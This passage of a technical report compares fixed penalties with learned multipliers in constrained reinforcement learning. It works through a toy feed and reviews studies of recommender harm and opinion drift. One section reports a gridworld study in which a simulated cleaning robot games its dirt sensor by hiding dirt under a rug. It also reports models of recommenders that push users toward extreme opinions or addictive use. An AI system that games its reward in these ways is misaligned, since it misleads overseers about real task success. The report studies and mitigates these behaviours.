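An *optimistic* update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the trend, so p starts to turn back before it overshoots. Applying it to λ alone would let engineers leave their reinforcement-learning code unchanged, but Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this is not enough in general. They also prove that the last policy converges when the updates to λ and the policy are both optimistic. Their proof is in terms of state and action frequencies,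 so the evidence that this works for neural networks is experimental.

A *damped controller* changes only how λ is updated. In the plain method, λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it falls slowly after harm drops. A proportional-integral (PI) controller adds a term proportional to the present excess, so the penalty drops as soon as harm does. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on their cosine problem, where no fixed weight gives the right answer. With strong damping, the method found the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, it oscillated or got stuck at one end. The damping coefficient also has to be tuned, though they cite a proof that any value above some threshold makes the method converge if it starts near the solution.

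### Charging only for the excess

A weighted sum charges for every unit of harm, including harm that the limit allows. A designer can instead charge only for harm above the limit:

maximise E − c × max(0, H − d).

In the two-post feed, there is no penalty while p is below 0.25, so the reward rises with p at a slope of 4. Above 0.25 the slope is 4 − 0.8c, which is negative for any c over 5. The best p is therefore 0.25 whether c is 6 or 1,000. If the penalty applied to all harm, any weight above 5 would give an all-calm feed.

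The classical result is that a penalty on violation with weight c recovers the constrained answer whenever c exceeds the multiplier, provided the trade-off has no increasing returns. With increasing returns, c may have to be larger. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, c must exceed 2, although the multiplier is 0.75. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violation from their criticism of fixed weights.

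The penalty has to apply to the average harm, but it is easy to write code that applies it to each post instead. A provocative post then gets a penalty of 0.6c, because its harm of 1.0 is 0.6 over the limit, and a calm post gets no penalty. This is an ordinary weighted sum with a different harm signal, and the feed switches from all provocative to all calm at c = 6.67.

The penalty for each additional unit of harm also jumps from zero to c as average harm crosses the limit d, so training tends to oscillate around the limit. Squaring the excess removes the jump but leaves some violation. With a penalty of (β/2) × (excess)², the best policy in the two-post feed still exceeds the limit by 5/β. Harm is 0.5 when β = 50 and 0.41 when β = 500. Raising β further makes training numerically difficult.

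The *augmented Lagrangian* combines the squared penalty with a multiplier, so β can stay moderate. With the update of Lu and colleagues, β = 50 and λ starting at zero, the best p is 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.281 in the first three rounds. The gap to 0.25 halves each round, and p does not oscillate.

Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best engagement and of the limit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², provided each round's problem is solved accurately enough. The bound on total computation, including the work inside each round, is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error could take 64 times as much computation. The full guarantee covers policies stored as tables and one simple parametric family. In a small grid environment, their method converged smoothly, while an earlier Lagrangian method oscillated.

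They also tested their method on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated control tasks with safety costs. It performed about as well as two established methods: PPO-Lag, which learns a multiplier alongside a common policy-training algorithm, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep costs within the limit. The method's better theory therefore brought no clear gain over these well-engineered baselines. Neither baseline uses a fixed weight, so the results don't show how a well-tuned fixed penalty would have performed.

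### Tuning a weight against tuning a step size

Ramirez and colleagues compare fixed and learned weights on the classification task where none of their 20 fixed weights hit the 70 percent target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, λ, 15 of them hit the target. The five smallest, including zero, missed it because λ didn't grow enough during training.

The learned runs that reached the target had a training accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed weight. The multiplier settled at about 1.83, and a designer who already knew this number might well have succeeded by using it as a fixed weight. In this comparison, a usable step size was much easier to find than a usable weight, because the step sizes that worked spanned more than four orders of magnitude.

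Tuning a weight can take several runs. They needed seven to find a network that used about half its connections. They started with weights of 0.001 and 1 and repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the share of connections used was within one percentage point of 50%.

| Training run | Penalty weight | Share of connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
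| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took nearly an hour, at about eight minutes per run. The authors rely on earlier work by Gallego-Posada and colleagues for the claim that a learned multiplier can meet this target in one run. In the authors' own timings, learning the multiplier added 1.6 percent to the running time here and 5.2 percent on the classification task, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

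The search was tedious, but it is weak evidence that a bad weight hurts performance. The authors say that overshooting the target does, yet training accuracy was nearly the same with a quarter of the connections in use (99.97 percent) as with half (99.99 percent).

### What happens as requirements accumulate

With several requirements, the designer has to choose the weights jointly. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues at the games company Ubisoft measured how quickly this becomes impractical. They trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and having energy left 99 percent of the time. They tried every combination of seven weights per requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

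| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Most |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement hardly interfered with the task, and the agent met it at all seven weights. Lava was often in the way, and the agent walked through it when the weight was low. High weights distracted the agent from reaching the goal. Each run took 3 million steps, so the runs in the last row used about a billion training steps in total and produced no good policy.

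A grid with seven values per weight is coarse, and the authors accept that expert knowledge or a better search would reduce the burden. The zero could also reflect slow learning, since an agent with a suitable reward might still have failed to discover the right behaviour in 3 million steps.

Their alternative is a Lagrangian method with three changes. The first restricts harm signals to *indicator costs*, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average of an indicator is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can directly set a limit such as "in lava at most 1 percent of the time". With an arbitrary cost, the designer may first have to train an unconstrained agent to learn what total is typical. In a feed, the natural indicator is whether a view leads to a report. However, an indicator ignores severity, so a mildly unpleasant post and a threat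 count the same if each draws one report.

Indicators also avoid a side effect of per-step bonuses, which give an agent a reason to prolong the episode, and of per-step penalties, which give it a reason to end the episode. A feed agent with mostly negative rewards, for example, could gain by making users leave. With an indicator, the designer can require the opposite behaviour by swapping 0 and 1, without turning a penalty into a bonus.

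The second change keeps multipliers from growing without bound. If an agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour, the multiplier for that behaviour keeps rising, and the resulting updates become large enough to destabilise training. Roy and colleagues therefore make all the weights, including the weight on the main reward, positive and force them to add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

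Training adjusts z₁ to z_K, while a₀ stays constant. The main reward gets whatever weight is left. With a₀ = 0 and three requirements at z = 3, each requirement has a weight of about 0.33 and the main reward only 0.016. An agent trained with these weights learns almost nothing about its task and could end up with a corner policy.

The *bootstrap constraint* addresses this by making task success a separate requirement, such as reaching the goal in a certain share of episodes. According to the slides for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, the main reward is weighted by the success requirement's multiplier while any requirement is unmet, and by the leftover weight otherwise. The multiplier rises while success is below target, so the task can compete with the other requirements. For a feed, the equivalent would be a minimum level of engagement alongside the harm limit.

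In a later description of the algorithm, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the policy learns from a random sample of stored experience, but the multipliers are updated using only the most recent steps. Old experience reflects the harm earlier policies caused, so using it to update the multipliers could prolong the swings. Roy and colleagues report that their approach can satisfy many more requirements at once than earlier approaches.

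### A "constraint" with no limit

The "constrained" method in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) is actually a fixed penalty. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can raise its reward by carrying dirt to the bin or by covering it with a rug. When trained on the sensor count alone, the robot covered two cells and delivered no dirt to the bin. With the fixed penalty, it covered none and delivered two of the four units of dirt.

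The training reward subtracts 2 for each cover and for any dirt still in the robot's hands at the end of an episode. This penalty never changes, and there is no limit on harm. The paper acknowledges this in its related work section, where it leaves a learned multiplier and a hard cap to future research.

A fixed weight is nevertheless enough in this environment. By the paper's accounting, the sensor's gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so subtracting 2 per event leaves deliveries minus penalised events, apart from discounting and a small navigation bonus. Any weight above 1 makes cheating a net loss. The designer has no trade-off to settle because the harm signal captures exactly the false part of the reward, whereas reports and blocks are far less accurate signals.

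The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement. The constrained robot trained for 800 episodes, against 500 for the unconstrained one, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained robot. The result also comes from only one layout. The robot's recorded cost of 1 with no covers means that it ended the episode still holding some dirt, although according to the discussion the final policy never abandons dirt.

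### When a violation makes other penalties cheaper

Some methods enforce limits without a multiplier. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, Constraints as Terminations, to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. When the robot breaks a limit, the method multiplies its present and future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. The paper caps δ at 0.25 for soft limits, such as walking speed, and sets it to 1 for hard limits, such as not falling.

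The factor also shrinks penalties, which is a problem because the motions that break the limits on speed and torque also tend to use the most power. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for its task and a penalty of 4 for using too much power. A violation with δ = 0.25 cuts the power penalty to 3, and a hard violation cancels it. If the task reward is only 2, the total is −2 without a violation and −1.5 with one, so the robot scores higher by breaking the limit.

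They fix this by making every part of the reward non-negative. The robot gets a bonus of up to a fixed amount for using little power and no penalty for using a lot, so a violation can only lower its total reward. The incentive to save power still weakens during a violation, because the factor shrinks the bonus as it did the penalty. Their argument is algebraic, and they did not train a second robot with ordinary penalties to measure how much difference the change makes.

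Robots with and without the soft limits each ran 5,000 simulated episodes. The limits cut the time spent over the knee-torque limit from 13.92 percent to 0.006 percent, but time spent over the speed limit fell only from 22.66 to 11.58 percent. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, and a robot that kept to 0.25 metres per second would need the whole ten-second episode to reach them. With δ capped at 0.25, going too fast was sometimes worth the loss. A soft limit of this kind therefore works as a bounded penalty, not as the guarantee that the word "constraint" may suggest.

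### The case for keeping a fixed penalty

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge the main objections to their own position. A fixed penalty fits into existing training code and adds no second update that can oscillate. In many applications, a little tuning gives an acceptable result, as their own search over network connections suggests. The tuning argument is strongest when there is one harm signal and training takes little compute, and Roy's grid shows that it weakens as requirements are added.

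A learned multiplier also has to respond to a harm signal that is often rare. If the limit is one report per 10,000 views and each update uses 10,000 views, a policy exactly at the limit will draw no reports in about 37 percent of batches and two or more in 26 percent, so the multiplier will move up and down even though the policy meets the limit. A penalised objective is just as noisy, but its fixed weight doesn't change in response to the noise.

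A policy can also meet its limit on the training data and exceed it with new users. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a penalty generalises no better. A stated limit does, however, give others a number they can check after deployment.

They also accept that a penalty is the better model when harm should be discouraged but no particular level is unacceptable. They object to using one for a requirement that is supposed to be firm. A team can describe lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning, whereas raising a harm limit visibly relaxes the rule.

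## Recommenders that change their users' opinions and habits

The viewers in the two-post feed responded the same way regardless of what they had seen before. Real recommendations can change what people think and want, which can change how much engagement and harm later recommendations cause. A penalty weight that suits current users may therefore stop being suitable as the system changes them.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) give a minimal case in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and every recommendation moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the content's stance. The recommender shows content with stance 1 to users above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else. If each recommendation closes a tenth of the gap, two users who start at 0.6 and 0.4 reach 0.86 and 0.14 after ten recommendations. Mixing in random content stops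 this drift, but in the paper's simulation of 100 users it also lowered engagement. De Pasquale et al. expect a better trade-off from a ranking rule with a minimum share for each viewpoint, because such a rule can select posts that contradict the user's opinion but suit them in other ways.

### An opinion model and its cost

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask when a weighted sum still makes sense in such a loop. In their model, a user's opinion on a topic is a positive or negative number. It moves towards the opinions of the user's contacts, the user's own inner belief and the stance the system recommends, and is also affected by the user's opinions on related topics. The recommender has exact data on every opinion and chooses a stance for each user and topic at every moment. It tries to minimise a weighted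 sum of six terms, with fixed weights, totalled over an unlimited future.

| Term | Quantity at each moment | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | opinion × recommendation | lowers it |
| Polarisation | opinion squared | raises it |
| Drift | squared distance from where the opinion would settle with no recommender | raises it |
| Exposure | recommendation squared | raises it |
| Mismatch | squared gap between recommendation and opinion | raises it |
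| Neighbour differences | squared gaps between the recommendations that connected users get | raises it |

Engagement here means alignment between a user's opinion and the recommendation, so it is high when both are strong and on the same side. Polarisation means an opinion's distance from zero, so it measures how extreme opinions are rather than how much users disagree.

The engagement term is the only one that can be negative in the cost, and it has no ceiling. If both the opinion and the recommendation double, engagement quadruples. The penalties quadruple too, so what matters is which side is larger to begin with. For one user and one topic, the problem is well behaved if the weights satisfy

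drift + polarisation + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² / (4 × (exposure + mismatch)).

When this condition holds, the cost is positive for every combination of opinion and recommendation except when both are zero. Standard control theory then guarantees a best policy that keeps opinions from growing without limit. For many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca use the smallest penalty weights and the largest engagement weight in the formula, except in the upper line of the right-hand side, where they use the largest mismatch weight. This version is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The penalty on differences between neighbours can make the condition easier to meet, but it does not help when everyone gets the same recommendation.

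### One user, worked by hand

Take one user with an inner belief of 0 and a pull towards it of strength 1. If x is the opinion and u the recommendation, the opinion changes at the rate u − 2x. Set the polarisation weight to 1, the mismatch and exposure weights to 0.5 each, and the drift weight to 0. With an engagement weight of g, the cost at each moment is

1.5x² − (1 + g)xu + u².

For an opinion of 1, the recommendation with the lowest cost is u = (1 + g)/2, and its cost is 1.5 − (1 + g)²/4. This cost is positive as long as g is below √6 − 1, or about 1.45, the same threshold as in the general condition.

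When g exceeds 1.45, the recommender can briefly achieve a negative cost at an opinion of 1, but the opinion falls back towards zero unless the recommendation holds it up. Holding the opinion at x requires u = 2x and gives a cost of (3.5 − 2g)x² per unit of time. The recommender can therefore sustain a negative cost this way only when g exceeds 1.75.

| Engagement weight g | Lowest momentary cost at opinion 1 | Cost of holding the opinion at 1 | Best policy |
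|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | u = 0.78x, opinion returns to 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.70 | u = 1.16x, opinion returns to 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.19 | 0.30 | u = 1.45x, opinion returns to 0 |
| 1.75 | −0.39 | 0 | none |
| 2.0 | −0.75 | −0.50 | none, cost has no lower limit |

At g = 1.6 the condition fails, so stability is no longer guaranteed, but a best policy still exists and the opinion still returns to zero, though it takes more than twice as long to halve as at g = 1. Meeting the condition doesn't make a policy harmless, because from g = 1.25 upwards, well inside the safe range, the best policy recommends content more extreme than the user's own opinion.

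The threshold is much more sensitive to the polarisation weight than to the mismatch weight. Doubling the polarisation weight to 2 raises the threshold from 1.45 to 2.16. No increase in the mismatch weight can raise it above 1.5, because a recommender can avoid that penalty entirely by matching the user's opinion, however extreme that opinion is.

### What can happen beyond the condition

At g = 1.75, the recommender does better the more slowly it lets the opinion fade. If the opinion starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate k, the total cost is −0.625 + k/2. A rate of 0.1 gives −0.575 and a rate of 0.01 gives −0.62. But at a rate of exactly zero, the opinion never moves, the cost at each moment is zero, and so is the total. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to −0.625, but none reaches it. Mariano and Frasca build a two-topic example that also has no optimal policy. A training run on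 such a problem would have no optimal policy to converge to, and every improvement would leave the user's opinion displaced for longer.

In another of their examples, an optimal policy exists and drives the opinion to infinity. With one choice of their parameters, the cost for the first topic is (u − 2.5x)². The recommender can keep this at zero by recommending a stance 2.5 times as strong as the user's opinion, and the opinion then grows at a rate of 0.5, doubling about every 1.4 units of time. The penalties on the opinion itself total 6.25 times its square, but the engagement reward offsets them exactly. Bringing the opinion back would raise the cost above zero, so the optimal policy lets it grow.

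A larger example has two topics and ten users who all influence one another. On the first topic, the differences between users shrink while their average opinion grows without limit. A platform that monitored only disagreement would see steady improvement. The average grows this way even though Mariano and Frasca include the users' inner beliefs, which add a constant pull. In another example, the inner beliefs mean that no controller of the usual form, a fixed response plus a constant correction, exists.

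### How this differs from a corner policy

In the two-post feed, every weight has at least one best policy with a finite score, but the best policy usually sits at an end of the trade-off curve. Here, the best recommendation rises smoothly from 0.78 to 1.45 times the opinion as g goes from 1 to 1.6, which is how a designer would want a weight to behave. At larger g, however, the scoring rule either has no best policy or has one under which opinions grow forever. A weight that gives a result between the two extremes is therefore useful only if a best policy exists at that weight and keeps opinions bounded.

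The runaway depends on the recommender being able to choose content of unlimited extremity, which no platform can do. Mariano and Frasca list unconstrained recommendations among their model's limitations. If recommendations in the worked case had to stay between -1 and 1, the opinion could settle no higher than 0.5. At g = 2, holding it there would bring a steady profit of 0.125, more than any less extreme constant policy would. The runaway would then give way to an ordinary corner policy of recommending the most extreme content on the platform.

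They propose using the condition to choose weights. A separate stability constraint would also work, but they prefer a cost that expresses the intended behaviour by itself. Their argument holds only if the model is roughly right, including its assumption that engagement means alignment. De Pasquale and colleagues, whose tutorial shares an author with this work, caution that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, and the survey of X users was consistent with this.

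### A recommender with no harm term

Users' habits can change as well as their opinions. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) simulate a user who learns how much social media to use and a recommender that learns what to offer. The user chooses through a mix of habit, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, and planning, which uses an internal model to predict consequences. Short use brings a moderate reward and little penalty, while long use risks bad after-effects.

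The recommender is a *bandit*, a simple learner that tracks the average payoff of each option and mostly picks the best. It chooses among four kinds of content, earning a reward when the user accepts and nothing or a penalty when the user refuses. Its reward therefore measures engagement but not harm. Over 900 simulations per setting, it learned which content the user found most rewarding. Bolis and colleagues conclude that it can steer users towards addictive behaviour this way.

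Simulated users who relied more on planning did better. When the authors hid the healthy state from users, so that planning no longer took it into account, many more became addicted. This is a plausible explanation of why overuse goes unnoticed, but the paper defines "addicted" unusually broadly, to include any user who does not follow the optimal policy, even one who is still learning. Despite the paper's title, the simulations only illustrate the problem and do not test a remedy, since they never add a harm penalty to the recommender's reward.

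### When the penalty has no effect

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, include a penalty for harm and find that it can be useless. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who doesn't click on anything it offers looks elsewhere, where harmful items are available. The recommender's reward is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user ends up with a harmful item.

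Suppose first that tastes are fixed. If the click probability is c and a share h of the user's own finds are harmful, the probability of harm is (1 − c)h. The reward is then

c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh)c − λh,

which rises with c for every λ. The best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to click on, whether λ is 0 or 100. A team could add a large harm penalty, see it in the code and still have a pure engagement maximiser.

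The penalty starts to matter when tastes change, because the share h then depends on what the system recommends. In the model, each item a user consumes shifts their tastes towards it, while a fixed underlying taste pulls them back. A violent thriller that is harmless in itself may get slightly more clicks than a comedy today but make the user more likely to seek out something worse tomorrow.

One way to handle this is to alternate between choosing the best recommendations for the user's current tastes and working out the tastes those recommendations lead to. The first step treats tastes as fixed, so λ has no effect on the recommendations it chooses. Chee and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their own method calculates how long-run tastes would respond to a small change in the recommendations and improves both together.

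They tested it on film ratings from MovieLens, a research dataset, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. Each test used 100 films and 100 users, with λ = 100.

| Genre | Their method: clicks, harm | Alternating: clicks, harm | Random choice: clicks, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0%, 5.5% | 77.4%, 7.0% | 48.7%, 16.2% |
| Sci-fi | 81.2%, 3.7% | 74.2%, 5.5% | 38.5%, 12.9% |
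| Fantasy | 64.9%, 3.4% | 66.2%, 3.4% | 22.3%, 8.2% |

In action and sci-fi, the method both lowered harm and raised clicks. The policy came to recommend films that resembled the average harmless film, and users came to like them. The paper claims that the method beat the alternatives on both measures in all five genres, but in fantasy the alternating method had more clicks and about the same harm. The headline improvement of up to 77 percent is relative to random recommendations.

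With a weight of 100, one percentage point of harm outweighs any possible gain in clicks. The recommender still has to be engaging to keep harm low, because the model assumes that a user who clicks isn't looking elsewhere. That assumption would fail on a platform whose own posts cause the harm. The ratings are real, but the users' reactions and changing tastes are simulated. The main tests also assume that harmful films shift users' tastes half as strongly as harmless ones, and the method's advantage shrinks as the harmful films' influence grows.

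### A misinformation controller that avoids the extremes

In *Learning to Control Misinformation*, Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025) directly penalise the emotional intensity of recommended content. In their model, each user's state is an emotional intensity from 0 (neutral or positive) to 1 (extremely emotional). The recommender shows everyone content of the same intensity, u. It minimises the squared gap between u and each user's state, which represents lost engagement, plus a penalty of ρu² per user. Users respond to their contacts and to the recommendations, and some resist moving from their starting state.

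The version that looks only at the present has a simple solution:

u = (average intensity of users) / (1 + ρ).

At ρ = 1, the content is half as intense as the average user, and at ρ = 2.5 it is a little over a quarter as intense. No finite penalty produces neutral content unless the users are already neutral. Because the terms are squared, each further step away from the users' state loses more engagement than the last, which has the same softening effect as diminishing returns in the two-post feed.

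This controller also avoids the runaway that Mariano and Frasca describe. Expanding the squared gap gives a reward for alignment and penalties on extreme opinions and extreme content that are just large enough to offset that reward. In their terms, the engagement weight is 2, the polarisation weight is 1 and the exposure weight is 1 + ρ, so the condition becomes 1 > 1/(1 + ρ), which holds for every positive ρ. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by measuring engagement as closeness to the user, which has a maximum, instead of as an unbounded product.

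To test how this affects misinformation, Pagan and colleagues took 4,000 statements from a fact-checking dataset, half of them false, and had a language model score their emotional tone. False statements averaged 0.537 and true ones 0.379. In a simulated network of 100 users, the share of false statements among the recommendations fell by about 76 percent when ρ rose from 0 to 2.5. The share gradually rose again when ρ was above 3, probably because some false statements are written calmly. The loss of engagement grew with ρ and levelled off around 3.

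A second network had six users, one of them fixed at maximum intensity. False statements fell by up to about 70 percent, with the best result near ρ = 1. The abstract says that median engagement improved in this network, but the results section describes it as nearly constant, and six users are too few to support a strong conclusion either way. The controller is also supposed to penalise novelty, but the simulations set that penalty's decay rate to zero, so they don't test it.

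Emotional tone is a weak harm signal. Penalising it would also bury true reports of an atrocity, and people who write false posts could learn to write them calmly, a change that the fixed dataset cannot capture. In the model, a controller that predicted users' future states did about as well as the one that looked only at the present. In the film study, by contrast, ignoring future tastes disabled the penalty. The results probably differ because the penalty on tone applies as soon as the system recommends something, whereas harm in the film study occurs only through what users later choose.

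### How much engagement a better policy costs

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a case where a platform can serve users better while losing very little engagement. The platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal enormously to a few users and slightly repel the rest. The platform records what users pick but not how much they enjoy it (their utility). If the users who love niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement always shows two popular items, so the platform never identifies those users.

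Their alternative first recommends one popular item and one niche item. It keeps recommending this mix while the user's choices suggest a taste for the niche, and otherwise switches to two popular items. The loss from using it depends on how heavily the platform discounts later rounds. At a discount factor of 0, only the present round counts.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
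|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A mixed pair gets 10.6 percent less engagement than a popular pair in the round where it appears. But the typical user doesn't pick the niche item, and the rule stops showing mixed pairs after about 1.1 rounds on average. Over the next hundred rounds, the loss is therefore about a tenth of a percent. A team that judged the rule by a one-day experiment could see most of the loss and little of the benefit.

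This is evidence that the trade-off is not always steep. The engagement-maximising policy is a corner policy, and a nearby policy benefits users far more while losing almost no engagement. But the 53 percent average comes from a vanishingly small share of users who gain enormously, while the typical user loses slightly during the trial. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme differences between users and a platform that doesn't know how tastes are distributed. When strong niche tastes were rare, a similar rule again gave up little engagement for a large gain in utility, provided the platform looked far ahead.

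The model includes enjoyment that the platform fails to measure, but no harm signal, and it assumes that each user's tastes stay fixed. Under that assumption, a short trial does little damage because it has no lasting effect on the user. If a few niche recommendations could change what a user wants, as they can in the film study, the damage would continue after the rule ended the trial.

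## Recommenders trained under limits on harm

Most of the evidence so far on recommenders that plan ahead comes from simulations. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 300 million daily users, has trained one on live traffic and describes it as a constrained Markov decision process. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, set out the design. The agent picks a video at each request until the user leaves the app. Its task is to

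maximise expected watch time, subject to (expected total of response i) ≥ Cᵢ,

where the other responses include likes, shares and comments. The limits are minimums because the platform welcomes most of these responses. A harm signal fits the same form if its sign is reversed.

### Why one critic was not enough

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a policy, called the *actor*, alongside a second model, called the *critic*. The critic estimates the return that the policy will bring from each state, which gives the actor a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. With a weighted-sum reward, one critic predicts the total of all the responses.

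Cai and colleagues object to this for two reasons. A single critic has a single discount factor, although a platform may want to look further ahead for some responses than for others. The responses also differ greatly in frequency. Every view produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing one, so variation in watch time masks the signal from shares. To compare the two approaches, they trained one critic on the sum of watch time and interactions and a separate critic on each. The separate critics' estimates correlated better with what users did, by 0.19 percent for watch time and 0.14 percent for interactions. The gains are small, though Cai and colleagues consider 0.1 percent significant.

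The paper argues against Lagrangian training mainly because it requires a search for good multipliers. Several constraints need several multipliers, and trying combinations of values takes too long when each training run is slow. Roy's grid of penalty weights had the same problem, but learned multipliers avoid it. The paper does discuss a method that learns its multiplier, reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), and argues that it scales badly to several constraints. However, the version tested in the paper adds the other responses to watch time with weights λᵢ, and the paper describes no rule for updating these weights.

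An earlier version of the work supports the reading that this baseline is a plain weighted sum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports eight results on hotel reviews for DDPG, a standard algorithm for a single reward. The 2023 paper gives the same eight numbers under the name RCPO. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a learned multiplier would have performed.

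### The two stages

The method replaces the minimums with a requirement to stay close to policies that are good at the other responses:

1. For each of the other responses, train a separate actor and critic to maximise that response alone.
2. Train the main actor to maximise watch time, with a KL penalty for moving away from each of the policies from step 1.

The best policy in step 2 has an explicit formula. With n policies from step 1 and the same penalty strength λ for each, the probability of showing a video is proportional to

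(geometric mean of its probabilities under the n policies) × exp(A / nλ),

where A is the extra watch time that the video brings compared with what the critic expected.

In the two-post feed, suppose step 1 trains a low-harm policy that still shows provocative posts 10 percent of the time. The odds of a provocative post in the final feed are then (1/9) × exp(4/λ), so the share of provocative posts is 14 percent at λ = 10, 25 percent at λ = 3.64 and 86 percent at λ = 1. As before, the KL penalty keeps the share from jumping suddenly as λ changes, but the designer can't set a harm limit of 0.4 directly and has to find λ = 3.64 by trial. If the low-harm policy never showed provocative posts, the final feed would never show them either, at any λ.

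The problem statement includes the minimums Cᵢ, but the algorithm does not use them. Cai and colleagues use one fixed λ for all the responses because this is more practical in production. They tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.1. Watch time fell as λ rose, as expected. Interactions, which a larger λ was meant to protect, were highest at 0.0001 and fell at both higher and lower values.

### Offline results and the one harm signal

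The main offline test used KuaiRand, a public dataset of 68 million views by about 27,000 Kuaishou users. It records clicks (38 percent of views), likes (1.6 percent), comments (0.24 percent) and "hate" (0.048 percent, or about one view in 2,100). Only "hate" is a harm signal. The other three are further forms of engagement, and even an angry comment counts in a video's favour. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes the negative feedback in this dataset as clicks on "Do not recommend" or "Report", so some of it records boredom or dislike rather than harm.

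Cai and colleagues restricted the test to the 150 most-viewed videos. They estimated how each policy would have performed by reweighting the logged views to match what that policy would have shown. The table gives changes relative to a policy that imitates the logged recommender.

| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one critic (RCPO) | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
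| Weighted sum, separate critics | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Pareto method | −7.4% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The first two rows matter most for the choice of formulation. Both methods use a weighted sum, but hate rose 28 percent under the first and fell 8 percent under the second, which gives each response its own critic and had about half a percentage point less watch time. A weighted sum with a reasonable weight can therefore still fail on a rare harm signal because training estimates that signal badly. The Pareto method looks for any policy on the trade-off curve. It found one with less than half the hate and much less watch time, which would suit some designers but not one whose main goal is watch time.

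The harm result is fragile, however. The methods were also scored by discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit to items near the top of a ranking. On that measure, the two-stage method reduced hate by only 1.24 percent, the weighted sum with separate critics reduced it by 7.36 percent, and the Pareto method increased it by 3.83 percent. Neither set of results includes margins of error, which matter a great deal for an event this rare.

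### Live results

The live test included no harm signal. Cai and colleagues split Kuaishou's users into groups, trained the policies for a couple of days and then measured watch time, shares, downloads and comments within one day. They compared the results with those of the platform's existing ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (RCPO) | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
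| Step 1 only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The paper counts a change of 0.1 percent in watch time or 1 percent in interactions as significant. The two-stage method's lead over the weighted sum in watch time is 0.07 percentage points, which is below that threshold, so its clear advantage is in shares and downloads. Comments fell under every method, which the paper attributes to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting.

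Kuaishou has since launched the method fully. This is good evidence that a large platform can raise watch time without losing rarer forms of engagement, but not evidence about harm, because videos that people share more may also get reported more.

### Whose harm an average limit restricts

Even if a recommender enforced a limit on average harm, the limit would not determine how that harm is distributed among users. For example, two versions of the two-post feed meet a limit of 0.4. In the spread version, a quarter of every user's posts are provocative. In the concentrated version, a quarter of users see only provocative posts and the rest see only calm ones. Both have engagement 7 and average harm 0.4.

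| Quantity to limit | Spread feed | Concentrated feed |
|---|---|---|
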